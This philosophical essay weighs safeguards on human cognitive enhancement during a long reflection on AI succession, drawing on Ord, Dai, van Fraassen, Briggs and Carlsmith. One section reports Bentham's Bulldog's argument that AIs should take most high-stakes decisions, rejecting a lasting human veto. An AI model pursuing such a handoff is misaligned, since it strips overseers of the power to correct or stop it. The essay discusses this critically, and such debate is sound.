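# Safeguards on human enhancement during a long reflection about AI succession

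## The long reflection and the problem of enhanced deliberators

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or much longer, in which humanity would make itself safe from immediate catastrophe and then deliberate about the future it wants before making irreversible decisions. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea. One decision to be made at the end of this period is about AI succession, the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who hold and shape the future. Here, "the verdict" means that decision.

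If people deliberate for centuries, some will probably take up enhancement, meaning any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities or alters their motives. Enhanced people might think about AI succession more clearly than anyone alive today. They might also come to want different things for no good reason, and if they were numerous or influential enough, they would decide the question for everyone else. Safeguards on enhancement are meant to allow the clearer thinking while preventing people with altered motives from making the decision for everyone.

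### What Ord and MacAskill proposed

Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In his plan, humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanently ruining its prospects is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards commits itself to one vision of the future. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the subject, reproduces Ord's statement of the aim. Through reflection, humanity should find the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. If they do not, it should find the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reasoning cannot bring people to agree, it should find the best conciliation between the perspectives that remain. In an endnote, Ord considers a deal that would divide the galaxies among different worldviews.

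Estimates of the time required vary by several orders of magnitude. Ord guesses at centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects other early statements, including a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that suggests tens of thousands of years. It also quotes two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill speaks first of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and then of perhaps a million years. MacAskill defends these figures by arguing that choosing a career deserves at least a few minutes' thought, and that tens of thousands of years are a comparable share of time for a civilisation that may last billions of years.

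A long reflection would postpone less than one might expect from such numbers. In the passages of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord asks for delay only before actions that could plausibly lock in a substantial part of humanity's future course, such as settling other galaxies. Life and progress in most areas would continue, and his model is the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields. People could take bold steps before they finished reflecting, as long as they were confident enough in the broad shape of their goal before each one. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also calls for many different cultures, fairly free migration between them as evidence of which societies people prefer to live in, and some means of stopping any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the others.

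Neither book made it fully explicit whether the reflection should happen before or after superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an online essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, proposed a related idea, and in the discussion that followed Dai asked Ord directly. Ord answered that he had meant the reflection to come first, and thought MacAskill had too. He argued that humanity does not have to risk building superintelligence. In his view, a well-managed world would build narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. It would delay potentially existential technologies until people were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a low-risk version, and would then adopt those that seemed worth having. MacAskill's 2018 interviews fit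 this account less well. He spoke of a world with "vast intelligence" at its disposal and of AI agents doing moral philosophy on humanity's behalf, with people keeping the final judgement or handing it over very gradually.

Ord also distrusts formal structures for the reflection. In his replies beneath *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he points out that philosophy had none over the last three thousand years, and that attempts to formalise moral progress could make it more likely to get stuck in a trap. This is a problem for proposals that rely on vetoes and voting rules. But in *The Precipice*, he recommends such devices for options that would close off many others: delaying the power to choose them or requiring a large supermajority, much as constitutions do. His caution seems to apply to organising the inquiry rather than to restrictions on a few irreversible acts, and AI succession is among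 the clearest candidates for such a restriction.

### AI succession and the routes to enhancement

Some open supporters of AI succession use the writer Dan Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" for the kind of AI to which humanity could rightly give way. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, adopts the phrase and describes how the change could come about without any dramatic moment. Governments might grant political rights to digital minds, those minds might come to outnumber humans many times over, and they would eventually make nearly every decision. The designer of a long reflection therefore cannot assume that succession will be decided in a single vote on a known date. But a long reflection can set a default for when no decision is reached or a proposal is blocked, which here is that AI succession does not go ahead.

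Methods of enhancement differ greatly in strength and maturity. Drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate are widely used, but trials in healthy adults have found only small and uneven gains. Embryo selection lets parents choose among embryos by their genomes. By 2025 a few American companies were selling predictions of intelligence, but a couple usually has only a handful of embryos, which limits the expected gain to a few IQ points. Embryo editing changes the genome directly. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first births from edited embryos and was widely condemned. He was aiming for resistance to HIV, a far simpler target than intelligence, which depends on thousands of genetic variants. In trials, brain implants have let paralysed people move cursors and produce speech, which restores lost abilities but adds no new ones. Emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain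 that thinks and acts as that person would, remains hypothetical. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

No existing enhancement method could by itself produce a class of people with greater insight than everyone else. The problem arises in a reflection that lasts for centuries, because stronger methods may become available in that time. Different methods would also strain ordinary political rules in different ways. A person can stop taking a drug, but an edited genome passes to children who never chose it, and an emulation might be copied a million times before an election.

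### Too flawed to judge, or too changed to represent anyone

The case for letting people enhance themselves starts from how badly they reason now. Dai objects to the name "long reflection" because it suggests that humans have only lacked time. He thinks they are not ready to build powerful AI or any other extremely powerful technology, because they are flawed in ways that more thinking time will not fix. He lists eight flaws. Humans have no workable moral framework, because each of the leading theories has serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they fail to notice that they are bad at it; he cites the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as the work of people who were trying to do the most good and trusted their own competence. Morality in practice is largely a status game, in which people in most places earn no credit for careful thought. The desire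 for power and rank drives much of human conduct, yet almost nobody discusses this when planning the future. People are easily led astray by flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical systems. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to repair their other faults. They also underrate the whole problem and turn to partial solutions.

Dai chose these flaws because he thinks they would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. A person with forty more IQ points may want status just as much and be better at getting it. Dai instead places his hope in the somewhat mysterious progress that humans have made on these matters over a very long time. He would protect the conditions under which it happened and give nobody the power to permanently derail the process.

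Ord accepted most of this. He told Dai that he saw the two proposals as parts of one thing, and said the list highlighted how people would have to change during a long reflection. So the proposal's own author does not expect the people who finish the reflection to resemble those who began it. He and Dai disagree about the order of events. Dai believes that humanity can secure itself only once the correction is largely complete, because in its early stages people might slide into bad values or end the process out of collective overconfidence. Ord would deal with the current emergencies first, and expects any later traps to develop slowly enough for people to see and avoid them. On enhancement, Dai's worry looks stronger, at least for the powerful methods, because a drug or an implant that subtly altered motives could spread in a few years, while moral fashions take generations.

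Other readers disputed the list itself. One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that hunger for status drives most people to do anything at all, that deference to mediocre institutions helps hold society together, and that the real bottleneck is large-scale coordination. Another asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. Dai's essay contains no test for this, and without a description of what a safe human would be like, nobody can certify that a given enhancement produces one.

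Writers on the long reflection have nonetheless mostly assumed that some enhancement will take place. In the Global Priorities Institute's definition, civilisation works out what is of value "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". MacAskill went further in one of the interviews that MichaelA quotes, calling higher IQ "strictly good" if everything else is equal, and he said much the same of empathy and factual understanding. That judgement depends heavily on the condition, which fails if the treatment also makes people more sure of themselves, less attached to their neighbours, or dependent on the company that supplies it.

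One objection to all this is that enhancement may change whose decision the verdict is. Ord writes that "we" will reflect on what "we" truly desire, and how much the identity of that group matters depends on which of his three aims is attainable. If there is a true answer about AI succession, the deliberators' role is to find it, and more capable deliberators are welcome whoever they are. If there is no such truth and the right answer is whatever humanity would converge on, changing the people changes the answer, and a verdict from minds with altered motives is no longer the original population's answer. If even convergence fails and the task is to conciliate the remaining perspectives, the danger is clearer still, because a perspective that enhancement has made rare will have few people left to bargain for it. Nobody knows at the outset which of these situations humanity is in. That uncertainty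 is the best reason, even for someone who believes in moral truth, to keep the original electorate in existence and in possession of some power.

MacAskill suggests finding out by seeing whether well-informed and perhaps "intellectually augmented" people with vast amounts of time would converge. He hopes they would converge on the correct view, and if they did not, he would be more doubtful that there was any fact of the matter. This test works only if the augmented people can disagree. If they had all taken the same treatment, they might agree because of it. That would be corruption, meaning a change of values or judgement that an enhancement causes and that does not track better reasons.

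*Reading List Preview* describes a milder form of the problem that arises without enhancement. The people who take part in a long reflection will be the reflective kind. After long study, they may conclude that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough, and lose sympathy with those people while believing that they themselves are acting for everyone's good. Enhancement would give them a better excuse for dismissing their opponents, who really would be slower.

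### Is enhancement one of the decisions to postpone?

Critics have argued that the plan defeats itself at this point. *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, states the objection that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement. These are the decisions humanity was supposed to postpone until it had reflected. On this view, achieving security conflicts with keeping options open throughout the process, so humanity cannot first make itself safe and only then reflect.

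The entry credits the objection to two writers, but the explicit mention of enhancement is its own. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) doubted that humanity could eliminate such risks before making consequential decisions, or sustain a reflection for 10,000 years without harming the people living through it. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argued that small local choices are often correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades add up to changes that could be reversed only at enormous cost. He thought that preventing such ordinary change for centuries would require a world government, much stronger and more intrusive than the coordination needed to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would get used to the resulting static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong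 consensus, a small group could then prevent it from ever ending.

Ord calls this a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until it was proved safe or until the reflection was over. He says they had in mind radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence and the spread of humanity through the galaxy.

The reply is fair as far as it goes, and it answers the objection that a long reflection would freeze the world. But enhancement falls between the two positions. A government could find and halt large projects like superintelligence and interstellar settlement. Enhancement would more often arrive through Hanson's small correlated choices, as when a student takes a pill, a couple picks an embryo, or a surgeon upgrades an implant. None of these choices is radical by itself, but together they could replace the electorate. Ord's rule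 would presumably prohibit emulation, which is clearly radical, and allow today's stimulants, but it gives little guidance on the many enhancements in between. Refusing enhancement doesn't keep the question open either, because a society that does so for a thousand years has decided that unenhanced people will do the deliberating, with all the flaws on Dai's list.

A more radical answer is to take the deliberation away from humans altogether. Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophically reflective AIs, whose values shift in response to argument, should eventually take most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The AIs must give strong evidence that they are not scheming, show aptitude for philosophy, hold stable preferences that change only for good reasons, refuse to lock in their current values, and prove themselves on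 lesser tasks such as running a company. He rejects a permanent partnership in which humans keep a veto, because he thinks people would use it to block the moral corrections they most dislike, which are probably the ones they most need.

If Bentham's Bulldog is right, safeguards on human enhancement matter only for a short transition, but his proposal faces two difficulties. First, one of his tests of philosophical aptitude is a survey of professional philosophers, so deciding which AIs to trust still depends partly on unenhanced human judgement, with the flaws Dai describes. Second, handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs already carries out most of AI succession, so it cannot be a neutral way of deciding whether to carry it out. In 2018 MacAskill considered a cruder version, in which people tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and do it, and called it reckless despite his sympathy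 for the idea of moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog's version is more careful, since he wants an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process such as a constitutional convention, though humans would still need the competence and authority to use that process.

AI might shorten the reflection without taking it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that automated cognitive labour could accomplish a great deal very quickly, and *For A Deep Reflection* concludes from this that AI-assisted thought might achieve more in a few years than humans would in a thousand. Ord's answer to Dai instead favours modest tools and ideally thousands of years. The timescale affects how safeguards can be designed, because a society with millennia to spare can observe an enhanced generation into old age before it permits the next step, while one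 that expects to finish in five years has to judge each enhancement almost as soon as it appears.

### Three policies

A society in a long reflection could ban enhancement, permit it within bounds, or leave it free.

The best-known argument for something like the first option comes from outside this debate. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that an ill-intentioned minority would use enhanced intelligence to do great harm. They want moral enhancement first, and think that if safe moral enhancement is a long way off, there is reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement. The bioethicist John Harris objects that this seems to support delaying progress that would save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend his objection by arguing that the proposal also threatens the development of moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu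 want most. Their point applies with some force to the long reflection, because a ban preserves the original electorate perfectly but may also hold back the people who would have to discover how humans could become fit to give the verdict. A ban suits someone who thinks that ordinary moral progress will suffice, given time.

At the other end, some people support free enhancement because they distrust the restraints more than the changes. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, has said that he would prefer such an age without constraints to a long reflection that never ended. Defenders of free enhancement could also borrow an argument that Bentham's Bulldog makes about AI. He argues that over long periods values either stay fixed, which requires a frightening sort of lock-in, or drift. If value drift (gradual change in what a society cares about, for better or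 worse) is coming anyway, strange future values don't count against any one policy in particular. But even if drift is inevitable, its speed and causes still matter. A society can notice and argue over a change that takes three centuries, while some people still hold the older view. It has much less chance to do so when a change arrives in a decade through a product, particularly when those who decline the product start losing their jobs to those who accept it.

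Most writers on the long reflection seem to favor bounded enhancement, though none of those discussed here has specified the bounds. Ord's rule of waiting for a low-risk version and then adopting it is a bounded policy in outline. So is MacAskill's wish to see cleverer and kinder people while locking in as little as possible. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* gave perhaps the best reason for small steps. Any process of reflection only approximates what people truly value, and its outcome depends on the path taken, since what someone learns first frames what they learn later. Moral intuitions about very unfamiliar situations deserve little trust, like a trend line extended far beyond the data. The commenter therefore advised taking a small step, observing the results and deliberating again. A bounded policy can draw on voluntary participation, a population that stays unenhanced,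 review of each step, reversibility, vetoes held by earlier selves and special rules for the final vote. It takes more work to run than either extreme, and it can turn into one of them if the reviewers approve everything or nothing.

### Four questions for any safeguard

Someone who has to design these limits, or to judge a set that others have designed, can put the same four questions to each.

1. Does it detect corruption? An enhanced person who has reasoned well and one whose treatment has bent their judgement may both reject what their neighbours believe, with equal confidence. A useful safeguard produces some evidence that tells them apart.

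2. Does it leave room for correction? Evidence of corruption is worth little if it comes after the verdict has taken effect, or if the only people able to act on it are those whom the enhancement has changed.

3. Does it leave the unenhanced real power? A right to be consulted does not meet this standard. Unenhanced people need to be able to stop or delay AI succession when the enhanced favour it, and to keep that ability as the gap between the two groups widens.

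4. Does it still allow people to become wiser? A total ban passes the third question easily and may fail this one, because the verdict would then rest with people who have every flaw on Dai's list and one less means of mending them.

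## Telling improved judgement from corrupted judgement

Detecting corrupted judgement requires a standard for when a change in someone's judgement is an improvement. Philosophers have developed such a standard most fully for factual beliefs, starting from a rule about how much people should trust their own future opinions.

### Trusting a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the rule in 1984 and called it Reflection. It concerns credences, which are degrees of belief running from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose that a person's credence in a claim A will be r at some later time. On that supposition, their credence in A should already be r:

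Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is credence now, Cr₁ is credence later, and the bar means "given that". Someone who is certain they will think rain is 70% likely tomorrow should think it is 70% likely today. If they are unsure what they will think, their credence today should be the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely they are to have each one.

Van Fraassen first defended the rule by showing that anyone who breaks it will accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that together lose money whatever happens. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he stopped relying on bets and argued from the example of a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. His manual for updating overnight implies that by 8 a.m. he will put the chance below 20%, whatever data come in. Either the forecast or the manual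 is defective, and he would be failing at his job if he ignored the conflict.

The rule implies that people should lean towards AI succession now if they are sure that their enhanced successors will come to favour it by reasoning well from true evidence. This is an uncomfortable consequence for a long reflection, so the exceptions to the rule matter a great deal.

In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not conclude today that they can fly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the known exceptions to the rule that people should trust their future beliefs into six types. One type involves forgetting. A person eating spaghetti tonight knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their later credence of 0.1 that they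 ate spaghetti tonight will be reasonable given what they remember, but they should ignore it now because they can see what they are eating.

Briggs's repair is to restrict the rule to people who are certain of two things: that they will respond rationally to their evidence, and that the evidence will be true. Nobody could be certain of either after an untried brain implant. For everyone who falls short, Briggs offers a second formula, Distorted Reflection:

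Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what the evidence supports. To find it, they list the courses of evidence that might leave them at r, subtract from r the credence each would justify, and average the differences, weighted by how likely each course is. D is negative if they expect r to be too low. The formula follows from the laws of probability, and Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes's theorem because it breaks a quantity that is hard to estimate into parts that are easier to estimate.

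### A worked example

Let A be the claim that the AI systems proposed as humanity's successors would be conscious. A woman considering an enhancement gives A a credence of 0.3 on her present evidence. She then learns that after the treatment she will give it 0.8. She is 90% sure that the treatment will leave her judgement sound, in which case 0.8 is what the evidence deserves. If it leaves her unsound, her later opinion tells her nothing and she should stay at 0.3. Her credence now should be

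0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

In Briggs's terms, D is 0.05, which is a one-in-ten chance of overshooting multiplied by an overshoot of 0.5. If she were only 50% sure of the treatment, her credence in A would be 0.55. If she were less than 40% sure of it, she should still think A more likely false than true.

The 90% in this sum has to be her confidence that she will be sound given that she ends up at 0.8, which may be lower than her confidence in the treatment before she heard where it would lead. Suppose nine treatments in ten leave people sound, only one sound person in five comes to believe A this strongly, and every unsound person does. Then out of 100 people treated, 18 reach 0.8 through good judgement and 10 through bad judgement. Her confidence that she is among the sound falls to about 64%, and her credence in A falls to about 0.62. When the likely fault in a treatment would push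 everyone in one direction, movement in that direction is some evidence of the fault. Agreement among people who took the same treatment does little to remove this doubt.

The formula also doesn't help anyone find the 90%. Briggs's example is an agnostic deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave with a credence of 0.9 in God's existence. The university might ruin the agnostic's standards. It might teach the agnostic to notice a kind of evidence, perhaps emotional, that they used to miss. Or it might do some of both, supplying real evidence and a habit of overrating it. Briggs can say what the agnostic should believe on each reading, but the agnostic has to decide which reading is right, and someone considering an enhancement is in the same position.

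Van Fraassen would rather defend the original rule than weaken it. He thinks that people who treat their future opinions only as something to forecast, like grey hair, ignore their own responsibility for them. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should answer that, now that she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind about materialism only for good reasons. Similarly, people whose chilblains ache before rain learn, as the condition worsens, to expect rain only after a sharper pain, so they don't mistake every twinge for a considered forecast. If the deficiency also destroyed the scientist's ability to make such corrections, van Fraassen would say that her later state was a disability and that its products were not her opinions, so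 the rule would not apply to them.

This is good advice for someone taking a mild stimulant. It helps less with an enhancement that slightly weakens self-correction, because the person with the weakness is also the one who must notice it. Van Fraassen admits that disability and sound judgement lie on a continuum, and gives the example of a diner who feels confident about driving home after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy.

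### Why values are harder than facts

There is a fact about whether the successors in the example would be conscious, and it does not depend on who is asking. If A is instead the claim that AI succession would be good, it is unclear what an unsound mind would be getting wrong.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes choices that people cannot make in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. Her best-known case is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful, and that no human could understand why. The person deciding cannot know what being a vampire is like until they become one, and by then they will have a vampire's preferences. The only people who can describe it from experience have already had their preferences changed. Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice can decide whether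 they want to discover who they would become. That may be enough for a private decision, but it is a poor basis for the verdict on AI succession, because people who never asked to make the discovery would have to live with its results.

Nicholas Agar makes a related argument about enhancement in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He thinks radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, both changes the standard by which people evaluate their lives and gives them reason to change it. A radically enhanced person might correctly judge by the new standard that their old friendships and achievements were trivial, while an unenhanced person can just as correctly object by the old standard to becoming someone who thinks so. Agar concludes that people have reason to prefer moderate enhancement. His argument also implies that if radically enhanced people are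 satisfied with the result, this is little evidence in its favour, since supporters and critics of radical enhancement would both predict their satisfaction.

A natural reply is to judge the change by the standards of an ideal version of the person, who knows everything relevant and has thought it through, rather than by those of the old or new self. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a strong form of this view, on which something is valuable for a person because their idealised self would value it. He finds the view attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what they want. But anyone who holds it needs a way to tell idealising a person from just altering them. This is hard because human values are a mix of habits, feelings and half-held principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into something definite, so there is no fixed goal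 whose survival could be checked.

Carlsmith illustrates how far the ideal self might be from the actual one by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. It cannot explain why, though it mentions an analogy with abstract jazz. When he asks whether the patterns are conscious, it says that the closest short answer is no. It tells him gravely that it would be a terrible mistake for him to create a world of happy puppies instead. He cannot tell whether it sees something precious or has become an alien that happens to be descended from him.

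He considers three ways of choosing the process that should settle such cases. The first is to pick a process on its merits alone, most obviously full information. But a person who knew every fact might still not know how to resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. The second is to use whatever process the person already endorses. Most people endorse no particular process, some would endorse one that kept them ignorant forever, and it is unclear why their opinions about processes should overrule everything else they care about. The third is to use the process that the idealised self would endorse, which is circular. It also excludes almost nothing, because someone who brainwashed a person into wanting only paperclips could easily make the victim endorse the brainwashing too.

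Because of that last point, designers cannot test an enhancement by asking enhanced people whether they are glad they changed. Some outcomes may still be better than others. Carlsmith notes that even if a person's possible ideal selves disagree, very few are likely to devote themselves to maximising helium, and a strong majority could still deserve some deference.

### The order of considerations

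Some of the disagreement would come from the order in which people meet ideas. Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* cites a model of deliberation in which attachment to a principle strengthens each time a person brings their views into balance. Two people who read the same two books in different orders can then reach different conclusions, because each is already attached to ideas from the first book when they read the second. Intelligence may not protect against this. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

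This suggests a test that a long reflection would have time to run. Gloor imagines a thinker who can make simulated copies of themselves and have some read Derek Parfit or Peter Singer before encountering a particular online community, and others afterwards. Without emulation, a society could run a cruder version of this test by giving matched groups of enhanced people the same arguments about AI succession in different orders. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, there would be little reason to defer to either conclusion. If they agreed, that would show only that the order made little difference.

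People can also choose how open to be to changing their convictions. Gloor distinguishes conservative reflection, in which people guard certain convictions against change, from open-minded reflection, in which they learn as much as possible before committing to anything. He places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and thinks both extremes are unwise for nearly everyone. Guarding every conviction makes reflection pointless, but people who guard none still have to decide what to study, whom to talk to and whether to trust an augmented version of themselves. Each of these decisions relies on convictions they claim not to have formed yet. Gloor adds that people are more familiar with basic moral questions than with the design of elaborate thinking environments, so it can be reasonable to settle some of the moral questions first. Even open-minded reflection has to become more conservative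 towards the end in order to produce an answer.

Someone about to be enhanced would need to decide beforehand which convictions the treatment may change. If they protect the belief that humans should not be replaced, still holding it afterwards shows only that the protection worked. If they protect no convictions and come out in favour of succession, nobody could tell which part of the change came from learning. The most informative arrangement is probably to protect a few convictions that almost everyone shares, such as a horror of cruelty, and leave the question of succession open.

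### Whether minds should converge

Moral realists believe that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist who also believes that good reasoning can find these truths will expect sound minds to converge on them. If two careful groups of enhanced people disagree about AI succession, this realist will conclude that at least one group has made a mistake. On this view, soundness means much the same for values as for facts, and the calculation that gave 0.75 applies to both, although nobody can look up the answer to a moral question afterwards.

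Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths, and many of them think the choice of procedure partly determines the right answer. Gloor, an anti-realist, compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and no further fact determines which of them has the ideal body. He thinks "doing good" can likewise be made precise in several defensible ways. On this view, two groups might disagree about succession without either being mistaken, so disagreement alone is not a sign of corruption. The anti-realist has to ask instead whether the people accepted the procedure before it changed them.

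A society that doesn't know which view is right might act as if moral realism were true, because it would lose less if that turned out to be wrong. Gloor accepts this wager for people without settled convictions, who should keep reflecting because they have little to lose and may discover that there is a moral truth. But people who already have a clear, considered moral view would give something up by deferring to a process that might replace it. This applies to unenhanced people who have thought hard about succession and rejected it, and the mere possibility of moral truth doesn't oblige them to defer to cleverer minds.

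Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* disagreed in 2026 about whether a reflection process can miss a person's "true values". The commenter who had recommended small steps thought it could, and that pursuing its output to the limit might end in catastrophe. A second denied that humans have true values of this kind, arguing that outside familiar circumstances people make up their values as they go and have a real choice about how to extend them. A third, also an anti-realist, thought that whatever emerged from a process they endorsed would be their true values.

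The first commenter answered with an analogy. Someone has to factorise a 2,048-bit number by whatever method they think best. They soon find the factors 2 and 7, then search for a hundred years without finding another. They conclude that the rest of the number is prime, but somebody then tells them another factor to try, and it proves them wrong. The same helper then hypnotises them with a pocket watch and leaves them believing that the whole factorisation is 2 × 2. Even the best available process can miss crucial information, and it also needs a way to distinguish helpful information from harmful information.

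The third commenter replied that a number has the same factors whatever method anyone uses, whereas in ethics, on the anti-realist view, the output of the process is itself the goal. That seems right, and it defeats the first half of the analogy for anyone who accepts anti-realism. But the commenter also granted that they did not know which process they would endorse, and that picking one felt more like trying to discover something about themselves than making a free choice. The pocket watch is troubling on either view, because the hypnotist could have implanted any factorisation and the victim's new belief therefore has no connection with the number. People can recognise that kind of fault from how a belief arose, without first agreeing on the right answer.

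### Signs of corruption

There is no known correct set of values to compare an enhanced person's values with, so whoever judges the change has to rely on indirect signs. The strangeness of a conclusion is a bad sign to use, though most people will notice it first. *A principled conservative impulse*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that many important moral truths sounded ridiculous to earlier generations. A panel that treated strangeness as evidence of corruption would have judged most moral reformers to be corrupted.

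Lost abilities are the easiest sign of corrupted judgement to measure. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay about raising intelligence with brain implants, predicts that most of the bad mental habits people might develop by modifying themselves, such as narcissism or confirmation bias, would also make them less competent. It describes a patient who could stimulate an electrode in her brain by pressing a button. She found that this gave her erotic pleasure, and pressed the button so often that she neglected everything else. Her problem was obvious, but the essay also names a change that would not make people less competent, a loss of empathy for outsiders. An enhanced person might do better than before on every test of reasoning and memory but no longer care much what happens to unenhanced people. Tests of ability would miss this kind of corruption, which is the most dangerous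 kind in people deciding whether AI should replace humanity.

Checking whether people keep their promises comes closer to detecting corrupted judgement. A commenter on the same essay would choose candidates for enhancement by whether they had kept promises that required real sacrifice when they expected no reward, and guessed that most successes would involve a mind that maintained a commitment as it grew. The commenter thought general kindness was a weaker safeguard because it could turn into a theory that existing people's atoms would be better used for something else. The essay's author thought a truly kind mind was unlikely to kill anyone for that reason. People can check whether a promise was kept without agreeing about ethics, but the result can mislead in both directions. A wiser person may break an old promise for good reasons after seeing that it rested on a mistake, while a corrupted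 person may keep every promise for as long as others are watching. Whether someone keeps small promises that they believe nobody will check is therefore more revealing than whether they keep a public oath.

It also seems reasonable to worry when people can't explain why they changed their minds, but they may still be right. Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, for example, might be entirely right and have only the analogy with jazz to offer. Nor does a fluent explanation show that someone's judgement has improved. In a Swedish experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of the answers that people had just given to a survey on moral questions. Many participants did not notice, and some argued persuasively for the opposite of what they had originally said. Enhanced people would presumably be even better at defending such reversed answers.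 *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* expresses the hope that greater powers of introspection will keep values stable, but a person can introspect sincerely and still produce a false account.

Other people may catch what introspection misses. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012, from empirical evidence, that reflection does not reliably improve beliefs. In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar objects that Kornblith's critique concerns people reflecting alone and neglects reflection with others. If Ambardekar is right, an enhanced person's explanation deserves more trust after hostile questioning than when they first gave it.

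Hostile questioning also reveals insensitivity to counterargument, which is probably the most useful of these signs. A person whose belief rests on reasons should become less sure when someone removes one of them. If no counterargument has any effect, the belief may rest on something other than reasons. Carlsmith discusses a version of the test based on the belief's origins, which is whether the same process would have persuaded the person of anything, as the pocket watch would have. He notes that this version can err in both directions. People come to love whichever home town they grew up in without being brainwashed, and some harmful ideas might work only because of their particular content. Stubbornness is also ambiguous, since a person who reflects conservatively will refuse to give up some convictions however clever the argument, and may be right to refuse.

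Corruption could also make people too easy to persuade. Gloor worries about arguments that succeed by exploiting features of human minds, and imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up everything else they value and feel that they have learned a moral truth. A fair test would therefore require the person to tell good arguments from bad ones. The examiners need to know which are which, so they would have to draw most of the arguments from subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics or forecasting. Carlsmith questions whether standards that work in those subjects have any authority over values. Passing would show that the person can still reason, but their motives might have changed.

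Results like these can change the 90% confidence in the woman's soundness assumed in the worked example. Suppose that 95% of sound people and 60% of unsound people pass a set of tests. If she passes, confidence in her soundness rises only to about 93%. If she fails, it drops to about 53%, and her earlier self should then move only to about 0.56 in response to her later credence of 0.8. When many corrupted people can pass a test, failing it is much stronger evidence of corruption than passing it is of soundness. The review panels and vetoes discussed in later sections have to account for this difference.

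All of these comparisons need a record from before the treatment of the person's test scores, their promises, which arguments they found strong, and what would have changed their mind. For emulations, the commenter who stressed promises suggested also leaving an unmodified version running, with the power to undo the change. That version could question its successor directly, but the commenter warned that this works much better if the successor stays honest about what it has become. Ordinary people cannot leave a copy behind, so without a written record, examiners would have to rely on the enhanced person's memory of what they used to think, which the treatment may have altered.

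## Making enhancement voluntary

Examiners can record a person's views before treatment only if that person cooperates, and the natural time to ask is when they sign up. Most people would expect a bounded policy to require consent, since hardly anyone thinks a society should enhance people against their will. But consent mainly protects the person who takes the treatment, and the verdict on AI succession will also bind everyone who refused enhancement.

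### What a volunteer agrees to

The nearest existing model is a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or influence the nervous system. The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2025. According to UNESCO's guide, employers may use such devices only if each worker actively opts in, after free and informed consent, and can opt out at any time. The guide also rules out implicit coercion, such as pressure from colleagues who already use the device. The Recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025), so it shows what governments accept in principle, but few may ever enforce it.

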